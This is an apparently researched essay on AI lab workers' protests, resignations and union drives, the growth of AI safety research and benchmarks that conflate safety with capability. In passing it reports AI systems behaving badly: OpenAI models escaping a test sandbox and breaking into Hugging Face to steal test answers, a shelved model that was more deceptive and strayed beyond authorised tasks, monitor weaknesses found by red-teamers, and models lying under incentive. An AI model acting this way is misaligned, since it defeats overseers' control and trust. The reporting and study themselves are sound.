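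The organisers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore the promise not to develop AI for weapons that it removed in 2025. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. Their wider campaign includes plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Targeting core products makes sense if the military uses the same model as everyone else.

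Google DeepMind's management rejected voluntary union recognition on May 19 but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). At the start of December, the staff had not voted. Steinhorn reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that the union would represent 1,200 people if more of them voted for it than against it. The organisers hoped more than half would vote.

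Winning union recognition might not give DeepMind staff a right to refuse work. Management argues that employees can bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* gives this argument some support, because it asks for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays". According to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, DeepMind's spokesperson used almost the same words to describe the request the company had declined. A recognised union could still press for more, and Google could agree, but it might not have to.

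The right to refuse work would probably have little effect on a weapons project unless most of the people able to do the work used it, because otherwise a willing colleague could take over.

The campaign may already have won a smaller concession. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now wants to amend a clause in existing employment contracts that bars researchers for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on AI for electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She then published the employment agreement containing the clause. If DeepMind amends the clause, staff will find it easier to protest. However, Steinhorn's account relies heavily on Liguori and two anonymous union supporters,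 and DeepMind may see its reasons for the change differently.

### Asking the government for a brake

In the largest staff letter of 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technology and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, and the letter was hardly a protest against their employers.

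A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, when it had 1,134 signatories. Nearly a quarter of them were anonymous, although several of their bosses had signed by name. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave the total as 1,324 on August 2.

The signers asked for the means to slow down, but did not yet ask any company to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some did want to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The wording let people with different views sign, but it did not require any lab to change its plans.

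Senior people at the labs supported the statement from the start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI also said in a company statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

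This support made the request harder for politicians to dismiss, but it makes the letter weak evidence of workers' power. A chief executive who believes no lab can safely slow down alone has good reason to want the government to slow every lab. The staff and their employers were asking for the same thing, so we can't tell who persuaded whom.

### How much influence do OpenAI's researchers have?

Curi reported in Axios in October that elite researchers are so scarce and expensive that they have enormous leverage over their employers, and that some have used it to change company policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. Researchers and other employees say they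 helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

People inside OpenAI like to think that their arguments worked. A company spokesperson told Curi that there was a lot of internal debate, but that OpenAI ultimately based its policy on what it saw in its own technology and how fast that technology was advancing. That explanation still leaves room for researchers' influence, because they see the technology first and explain it to the executives. A source close to the Trump administration was certain of that influence and complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company. But a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner, so people in and around the administration disagreed about what had happened.

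These reports can be consistent with what Google's employees told Nolan about losing power, because a company can lay off ordinary engineers while competing fiercely for a few dozen researchers. Belfield worried that workers' bargaining power would fall as universities trained more people. Instead, that power seems to have become more unequal, and a protest's success may now depend less on how many people sign than on whether they include anyone the company badly needs to keep.

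Even scarce skills don't protect every AI worker from being fired. On October 1, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said that a thorough investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's leaders arguing that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

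Outsiders can't easily judge the dismissals without knowing what information was involved and what the three did with it. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, and their colleagues may still become more cautious, especially if they aren't sure what the rule forbids. A company with valuable secrets needs some rules like this, but safety researchers often need to discuss sensitive information to warn anyone effectively.

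At Anthropic, by contrast, several employees publicly endorsed the concerns of Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over the company's safety practices. Curi doesn't report that Anthropic punished any of them.

### Did any protest change what companies trained?

| Action | Result by early December 2026 | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | Google left the project, while other contractors continued it | Permitted uses, and for a time what Google would build |
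| KAIST boycott, 2018 | KAIST ruled out work on autonomous weapons | Capabilities, if KAIST had planned to build any |
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | Altman returned as chief executive | Leadership |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Google and OpenAI made deals with the Pentagon | Aimed at permitted uses, mostly without success |
| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | Talks, a vote to come and perhaps a looser contract | Leadership, through its treatment of staff |
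| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Support from OpenAI and some politicians | Public policy |
| Criticism by OpenAI researchers, 2026 | A cancelled donation and support for two state bills | Public policy, if the researchers caused the change |

The 2018 cases come closest to showing that protests changed which capabilities were built. Google stopped applying its image recognition to drone footage for the Pentagon, but others built the capability. KAIST may have had no autonomous weapons work to give up. None of the 2026 protests clearly led a frontier lab to leave a capability out of its models.

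OpenAI did pause its model training that summer, but for a different reason. On July 21 it disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman said the incident forced the pause, Axios reports. OpenAI deactivated one of the two models, an internal research prototype, encrypted it and closed it to its researchers, according to Nolan's article on the July letter. The accident therefore affected OpenAI's training more directly than any letter did, although the pause was temporary.

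For comparison, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

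No published account appears to credit staff pressure for the decision. Curi's article on researchers' influence came out four days after the news and doesn't include it among the examples. OpenAI employees did still matter, because they had to design the tests, run them and report a result the company wouldn't have wanted. But they were doing their jobs, and the company had given someone the authority to act on what they found. This arrangement may be a more dependable way for researchers to stop a model than a petition, though it works only as long as executives respect the standards.

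Also, OpenAI shelved the model after training it, so it withheld a capability that already existed. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Anthropic may be an exception. Zarkesh described decisions to delay a large training run and move researchers to safety work, which affect at least the timing of training. Staff may have influenced these decisions, but Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown himself in September, so his employees did not necessarily force him into it.

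### Incidents and public opinion

Executives may have changed course in 2026 mainly because of events outside their companies. People close to the labs told Curi that executives had adapted as the political backlash against AI grew and safety incidents drew more scrutiny. Once some regulation looked inevitable, companies had a reason to help write it instead of opposing it. If this explanation is right, OpenAI would have supported the Illinois and California bills even without pressure from its researchers.

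The order of events in July fits this explanation fairly well. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week before the "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said society might need more time to prepare for new capabilities. When US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he cited both the escaped models and the warnings of the people building AI.

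But incidents and staff pressure may strengthen each other. A breach gives worried employees a specific event to organise around, and an executive who fears losing researchers has more reason to take it seriously. The cancelled donation is probably the best evidence that OpenAI's staff had some influence of their own, because researchers had criticised the political group that was due to receive it. But Brockman may have concluded that the group was becoming an embarrassment outside the company as well.

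The dispute over military contracts helps separate these influences a little. On regulation, OpenAI moved toward what its researchers wanted, but incidents and public opinion were already making that attractive to the company. On military work, the government was pushing hard against what employees wanted, and hundreds of employee signatures at Google and OpenAI didn't stop either company from making a deal. Anthropic resisted the same government, but its chief executive had set the limits himself, so employees only had to persuade him to keep to them.

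## Does it help for a safety-minded researcher to leave a frontier lab?

Researchers who can't change what their lab trains can at least stop helping to train it. Several left frontier labs over safety in the late summer and autumn of 2026, while colleagues who shared their fears stayed. The two groups disagreed mainly about where a worried person could do the most good.

### Three departures and a letter

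Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He worked on pretraining, the early stage when a language model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself.

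Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026). He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners eventually. He objected to the race itself, so moving to a more careful lab would not have solved his problem.

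He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He could have kept them by waiting, so he evidently valued leaving at once more than the shares. He still held shares in OpenAI.

Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, left in late August. He and Josh Engels, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, chose to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that they will investigate cases where AI systems depart from human instructions or intentions.

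In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks even holding progress at its present pace could be a win. But he doubts politicians will act while outsiders can't see what is happening, because a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He left to help make the labs' work visible.

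In an open letter on October 8, Bengio told researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work there doesn't slow the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also wrote that for years he had told himself catastrophic risks were remote, because he needed to believe this to keep doing work he loved. If he is right that other researchers do the same, insiders will tend to overestimate how much good they do by staying. But Bengio has a stake in their decision, since he wants some of them to join LawZero, his non-profit.

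### Reasons to stay

Bengio concedes that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. They can study models that outsiders haven't seen, and they may be able to change how the company trains the next one. Joe Carlsmith, unlike Benton, joined a lab to do this kind of work. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he left a large charitable funder to help design Claude's character.

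In an older online exchange, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, someone urged all lab staff to quit. One reply argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capability research but care much less about the risk, so the lab would move nearly as fast with less caution. People who stay can also influence colleagues.

This effect could be large if many worried people left. Imagine a lab with 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are seriously worried about a catastrophe. If half of those 200 resign and the lab replaces them with 100 people, 20 of whom are worried, the worried share of researchers falls from 20 to 12 percent. The lab then has fewer people who would report an alarming test result or press managers to publish it.

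However, claims of influence inside a lab are hard to prove. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, turntrout, a former safety researcher, describes spending months testing whether someone powerful at Google would refuse to break the company's promises on military AI. A proposal received no attention until Google had signed its Pentagon deal. Readers can't check the private conversations behind this account, as turntrout acknowledges. The account is also about how AI may be used, and managers might listen more to researchers on a technical question, such as how to test a model.

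Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the company with three colleagues to found an AI start-up. He had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), in a note added in August, credits him with honouring that pledge by leaving. Since he was also founding a start-up, the pledge may not have been his only reason.

### Adding up the effects

The two sides are mostly disagreeing about the sizes of four effects, which we can put into one sum:

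Effect of leaving = C(1 − r) − S + W + P

C is how much the researcher speeds up the lab's capabilities. Replaceability, r, is the share of that speedup the lab recovers through someone or something else. S is the safety work and influence the lab loses that a replacement would not supply. W is the value of the researcher's work elsewhere, and P is the effect of the departure on the public, politicians and other researchers.

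All of these terms need the same unit, so let one point be the benefit of delaying the lab's next model by one day. This assumes that delay is good. Anyone who expects a less careful rival to take the lead would count the first term as zero or negative.

Here is the sum for two researchers, with invented numbers and no public effect.

| Part of the sum | Pretraining researcher | Safety researcher |
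|---|---|---|
| Contribution to capabilities (C) | 10 | 1 |
| Share the employer recovers (r) | 80% | 80% |
| Capability progress lost after replacement | +2 | +0.2 |
| Safety work and influence lost (S) | −1 | −6 |
| Work done elsewhere (W) | 0 | +4 |
| Public effect (P) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | −1.8 |

Leaving does some good in the first case and harm in the second. For the pretraining researcher, the result depends on how much of the contribution the employer can recover. If it recovers 95 percent instead of 80 percent, the lab loses only half a day of progress, and the total becomes −0.5. The break-even point is 90 percent. Nobody outside the labs knows the true figure, and it must vary a great deal between a new recruit and the only person who understands some part of the system.

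Replaceability hardly matters for the safety researcher, because the total would still be −1 even if the employer recovered nothing. Leaving helps only if the researcher can do almost as much good outside, since the total is positive only when the work elsewhere is worth more than 5.8 points. On this reckoning, Benton's choice makes sense if he thinks that the labs most lack outside scrutiny and that METR can supply it.

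The capabilities row for the safety researcher is also open to dispute. RLHF began as safety research and helped make ChatGPT a success. Someone who thinks most safety work at the labs has this effect might raise the contribution to capabilities from 1 to 15. The lab would then lose three days of progress, even with a replacement, and the total would be +1, so leaving would do good. Those who defend the work reply that avoiding all contributions to capabilities would mean avoiding most useful safety research.

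The public effect could outweigh everything else in the table, but it is very uncertain. If one public resignation in five were worth 10 points and the others nothing, the average would be 2 points, just enough to make the safety researcher's departure worthwhile. A quiet departure would not have this effect. The average would probably fall as resignations became common and newspapers covered them less.

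### When a group leaves

An employer can usually replace one person by hiring or by moving staff between teams. Replacing 50 who leave at once is much harder, and the substitution formula implies that each further departure then slows the lab more. Suppose 50 pretraining researchers like the one in the table leave together, and the lab recovers only 40 percent of their contribution. Each departure sets the lab back six days instead of two. The total benefit is 250 points, compared with 50 if they had left one at a time and the lab had replaced each as easily as the first.

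Safety researchers may do more harm by leaving together than by leaving separately. When one leaves, colleagues can continue much of the work, but when a whole team leaves, the lab may have nobody who knows how to run its tests. A mass departure would therefore do good mainly if it frightened the company or the public into acting, or if the team could continue its work elsewhere.

### Staying to organise

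A group of researchers can also threaten to leave. If the threat works, the lab changes its plans and keeps its safety researchers, which avoids the drawback of leaving. The writer Scott Alexander discussed organising inside the labs in a November 2026 essay, and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is an attempt to do this.

The staff at DeepMind in London chose a trade union, but American law makes this route difficult. American employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over business strategy, which would include most decisions about what to train. The law doesn't protect supervisors' right to unionise, which may exclude some of the team leaders a lab would miss most. If staff strike for better conditions, the company can hire permanent replacements, a greater risk for researchers whose visas depend on their jobs.

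Staff could instead sign a joint pledge to resign if their company crosses certain lines. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret and tell the company only how many people had signed. Managers have little reason to fear losing one researcher, and a joint pledge would solve that problem. It would also make it harder for signers to talk themselves into staying after the company crosses one of those lines.

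Choosing which lines should trigger resignations would be hard. Few people would give up shares worth millions of dollars over a minor lapse, so managers wouldn't believe a threat to resign over one. But by the time a company has done something serious enough to make hundreds of people leave, it may be too late for their resignations to help. Managers could also obey the exact words of the pledge while ignoring its purpose. OpenAI's staff avoided these problems in 2023 because they had one clear demand, that Altman return.

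### Staying but refusing capability work

A researcher can also stay and decline to work on capabilities. Either way, the lab loses their capability work and has to find someone else to do it, but if they stay, it keeps their safety work and influence. In theory, then, refusing is better than leaving for anyone who can do useful safety work inside the lab and whose departure would attract little attention.

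It is less clear that employers would allow this. Supporters argue that firing a respected person for refusing on moral grounds would look bad to colleagues and the press. Sceptics expect the company to move them to an unimportant role and wait for a better excuse to fire them. At least one OpenAI researcher has followed such a rule since joining, studying how RLHF goes wrong but avoiding work that would directly improve it. But this researcher already had a good reputation in the field and an unusually relaxed first manager.

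Staying at a lab but refusing capability work suits safety researchers better than pretraining researchers like Coxon, who would be refusing nearly their whole job and would have to move to another team. Zarkesh's report that Anthropic moved many capabilities researchers to safety work suggests that such moves are possible, at least when managers want them. Outsiders also can't verify this kind of refusal as easily as a resignation, and the line between safety and capability work is blurry enough that researchers can fool themselves about which they are doing.

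### What followed the resignations

Coxon's departure did lead colleagues to speak publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, counted two current Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, wrote that support from important staff who were staying set this resignation apart from earlier ones. Benton had already left, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain his reasons sooner than he had planned.

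Hubinger's statement is evidence for both sides. He might not have made it without Coxon's resignation, but it carried weight because he was still responsible for the work he was describing.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next evening, Mills reports, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. But Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, with less effect. A researcher who resigns hoping for similar attention will probably not get it.

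Any effect on Anthropic is harder to establish. Amodei called for a slowdown later that month, and on September 18 the company released new data on automation, oversight of AI agents and safety spending, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026). But Amodei had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, so he was already moving in this direction before Coxon left. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and his absence probably did little to slow its research.

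People who move to an evaluator can keep some access to the labs. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report, and said in November that the company had understated how much its progress was accelerating. Benton and Engels may not have been involved, but Benton left Anthropic to provide this kind of scrutiny.

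The labs still have a lot of control over what evaluators can tell everyone else. When METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

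## Can more of the field be drawn into safety research?

Benton and Hubinger work in safety research, which tries to make AI systems reliable, understandable and responsive to human oversight. The specialty hardly existed before 2015, but it now offers jobs, grants and places at the leading conferences, so researchers can move into it without resigning in protest or giving up prestige. A fairly small group of people set out to make this possible, so the specialty's growth is a good test of whether anyone can deliberately change what a field rewards.

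### From the fringe to the conferences

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For years most AI researchers ignored his warnings about superintelligence. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics considered people with such worries "very fringe".

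In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, brought some of these people together with leading AI researchers in Puerto Rico. An open letter from the meeting called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, a goal few people could object to. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects.

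*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, turned concerns about AI safety into research topics. Their main example is a cleaning robot. If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it may learn to switch off its camera. It may also knock over a vase to finish sooner if the reward doesn't account for the damage. The other problems are how to supervise a system when human feedback is scarce, how to let it explore safely, and how to keep it reliable in conditions it didn't meet in training. A student could study any of these in a small simulation and publish the result without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

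In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Only 3 percent of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey still named existential risk as their greatest worry, but Hinton and Bengio made it much easier to work on the subject without seeming eccentric. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years.

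### A recipe for a movement

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compare the growth of new fields to that of social movements. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes their four main propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people object to the field's main direction. It is more likely to succeed when it has resources such as funding and jobs, when its members have places to spend time with potential recruits, and when they frame their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field.

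Safety research fits all four. Yudkowsky had the grievance early but had little standing among AI researchers. It spread when people with more standing took it up. Donors supplied the money. Student groups, online forums and fellowships kept recruits in contact with the movement for months or years, and *Concrete Problems* framed its concerns as ordinary machine learning problems.

Some of this was deliberate. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, interviewed Frickel six months before the Puerto Rico meeting. Frickel told him that the theory, in applied terms, was "something like a recipe" for changing a field, though it was still being developed.

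Frickel and Gross's theory is so broad that it is easy to fit to a successful movement. They also based it on case studies, and movements that fail early are seldom studied. The theory is more useful for explaining which kinds of safety research grew. From 2019 to 2026, the three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) accepted 657 papers on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and 457 on training models to behave as intended. They accepted only nine on control, which tries to prevent serious damage even if a model is working against its developers. Many universities can do interpretability research on small public models, and the results look familiar to reviewers. Reviewers of control papers have to take seriously the stranger possibility that a model would work against its developers. Control is also a newer topic, and safety researchers publish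 much of their work outside conferences, so the gap in actual research is probably smaller than the gap in accepted papers.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe the same movement more critically in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. In their view, these sustain a community whose moral convictions and factual claims have become hard to separate. A student might join a reading group, choose a career on the community's advice, take a job at an AI company and then follow research mainly on the community's forums. Members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community's ideas a wide reach.

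The places that attract recruits can also isolate them from the rest of the field. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Transformer reports that language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. This isolation probably makes it harder to recruit established researchers, who have little reason to join a specialty where people don't read their work.

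### How many people work on safety?

Any total depends on what counts as safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition that includes every project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so a study of biased hiring software would count. Many safety researchers and organisations use the term more narrowly, often for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The figures below are closer to the narrow meaning.

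| What is counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers, in full-time equivalents | About 300 (2022) | About 600 (2025) |
| People in AI safety policy, governance and advocacy, in full-time equivalents | About 100 (2022) | About 500 (2025) |
| Safety papers accepted at the three conferences | 9 (2019) | 999 (2026, before NeurIPS) |
| Safety's share of all accepted papers | 0.3% (2019) | 8.3% (2026, before NeurIPS) |

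The staff figures are rough estimates from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The 2025 count covers more organisations than the 2022 one, so some of the apparent growth comes from better counting. Estimates for past years have also tended to rise when revised. If the 2025 figure is too low by a similar amount, the true number of technical researchers could be 900 to 1,200. Safety teams inside the labs are especially hard to count from outside. Using a rough estimate of AI company staffing, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

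The paper counts come from a language model that classified all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract. It put work on fairness, factual errors and explainability into categories other than safety, so the simple definition would give a much larger total. The boundaries are fuzzy, since interpretability counts as safety but the closely related field of explainability doesn't.

Most fellowship graduates seem to stay in safety research. In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 78 percent of those who replied were working on AI alignment or control, some of them independently. About 1 percent were working on capabilities. Only 46 percent replied, though, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to respond. Many would have gone into safety research without the fellowship.

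### Did the field change direction?

Between 2019 and 2025, the three conferences went from accepting 9 safety papers a year to accepting 744, and from 2,692 other papers to 11,505. Safety's share grew quickly, but the conferences added 12 other papers for every additional safety paper. So far, safety research has grown without displacing capabilities research.

Staff numbers follow a similar pattern. The 2025 estimates imply that technical safety staff grew by about 21 percent a year. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78 percent a year. The comparison is unfair because many of OpenAI's new employees don't do research, and because the safety estimate assumes that each organisation always had its present number of staff, which leaves out any growth after it was founded. Even so, only a large correction would close the gap between the two growth rates.

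These counts don't measure whether individuals changed course. Myers found that established scientists demand a lot of money to change topic, and fellowships avoid much of this cost by recruiting people who haven't yet specialised. A fellow changes the field's direction if they would otherwise have joined a capabilities team, but only makes the field larger if they would have become a physicist. MATS turns away most applicants, so it could compare the later careers of people it narrowly accepted with those of people it narrowly rejected, much as Miserocchi and colleagues did with conference papers.

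Some evidence suggests that interest has spread beyond the original community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a detectable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one. The method misses some links, but the change is large. Many outsiders have either taken up safety problems or started to describe their existing work as safety research. Some of both seems likely, since the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, which researchers had long studied for other reasons.

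Adding safety researchers also doesn't guarantee more influence over frontier models. OpenAI's Superalignment team had people and prestige but couldn't get the compute it had been promised.

### When a safety score measures ability

Once safety research brings grants and good publicity, researchers and companies have a reason to present capability work as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily existing benchmarks allow this.

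They first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability. They took the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and rescaled them so that each test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, so one number could stand in for general ability fairly well.

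They then ranked the models by general ability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6D / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models, and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. For four of them the two ranks differ by one place, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

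About half the benchmarks closely tracked general ability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise what people consider right and wrong. That is about as high as the correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests. It was only 0.29 for CrowS-Pairs, which measures social stereotypes. Dan Hendrycks, the study's senior author, had led the creation of ETHICS, so the team applied its analysis to its own work too.

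Labs that train more capable models may also work harder to make them safe, which would produce the same correlations. But the results were similar for base models, which haven't had the training that turns them into chatbots, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

A property can be important even if its correlation is high. Ren and colleagues argue that such a property will probably improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that growth won't solve. The advice is sensible if the benchmark measures what matters, but a model can score well at identifying what people consider wrong and still do those things.

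Later tests have tried to separate a model's knowledge from its behavior. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gave models a reason to misstate a fact, then asked about the same fact in neutral terms. It counted the first answer as a lie if it contradicted the second. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

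*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use harmful tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16.

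The F1 score is also easy to game. In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7 percent of the time. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks after testing seven models, but it vanished once they had tested 18.

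These results strengthen the case for drawing more people into safety research, because honesty and harm avoidance don't seem to come automatically with ability. But newcomers will work on whatever gets them published. If reviewers reward scores that rise with a model's size, safety research could keep growing while much of it duplicates what the labs would have done anyway.

### Did donors choose the agenda?

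Critics object that a few wealthy donors, rather than researchers, decided what safety research would be about. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. At the three conferences, 120 safety papers acknowledged its support, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic donor.

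In Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described how the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching. Ahmed said the professors treated the money as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. Ahmed contrasted this with tobacco-funded research, which comes with disclosures, and said that people on the movement's forums had suggested playing down its connection to effective altruism. Better disclosure would be an easy improvement. But if the professors didn't notice the donor's ideas, the money may have changed how they spent their time more than what they believed.

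When safety research is called illegitimate because it depends on patrons, the usual reply is that most fields begin with them. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation named molecular biology in 1938, and the foundation paid for much of the early research. DARPA played a similar role in speech recognition. If patronage discredited a field, it would discredit most of modern science. This answers the charge of illegitimacy, but not the charge that safety research is too narrow. When a few funders agree, research on other approaches can be underfunded, as neural network research was for years while ARPA supported symbolic AI.

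Safety research has had one accidental test of its dependence on a donor, when the Future Fund closed after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was still strong afterwards, but the test was mild because other donors remained.

Researchers also choose many of the topics that donors pay for. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects offered by four fellowships and treated them as evidence of senior researchers' agendas. But donors' and researchers' preferences are hard to separate. Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings, "misguided", and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He isn't neutral, since he leads a safety organisation with different priorities.

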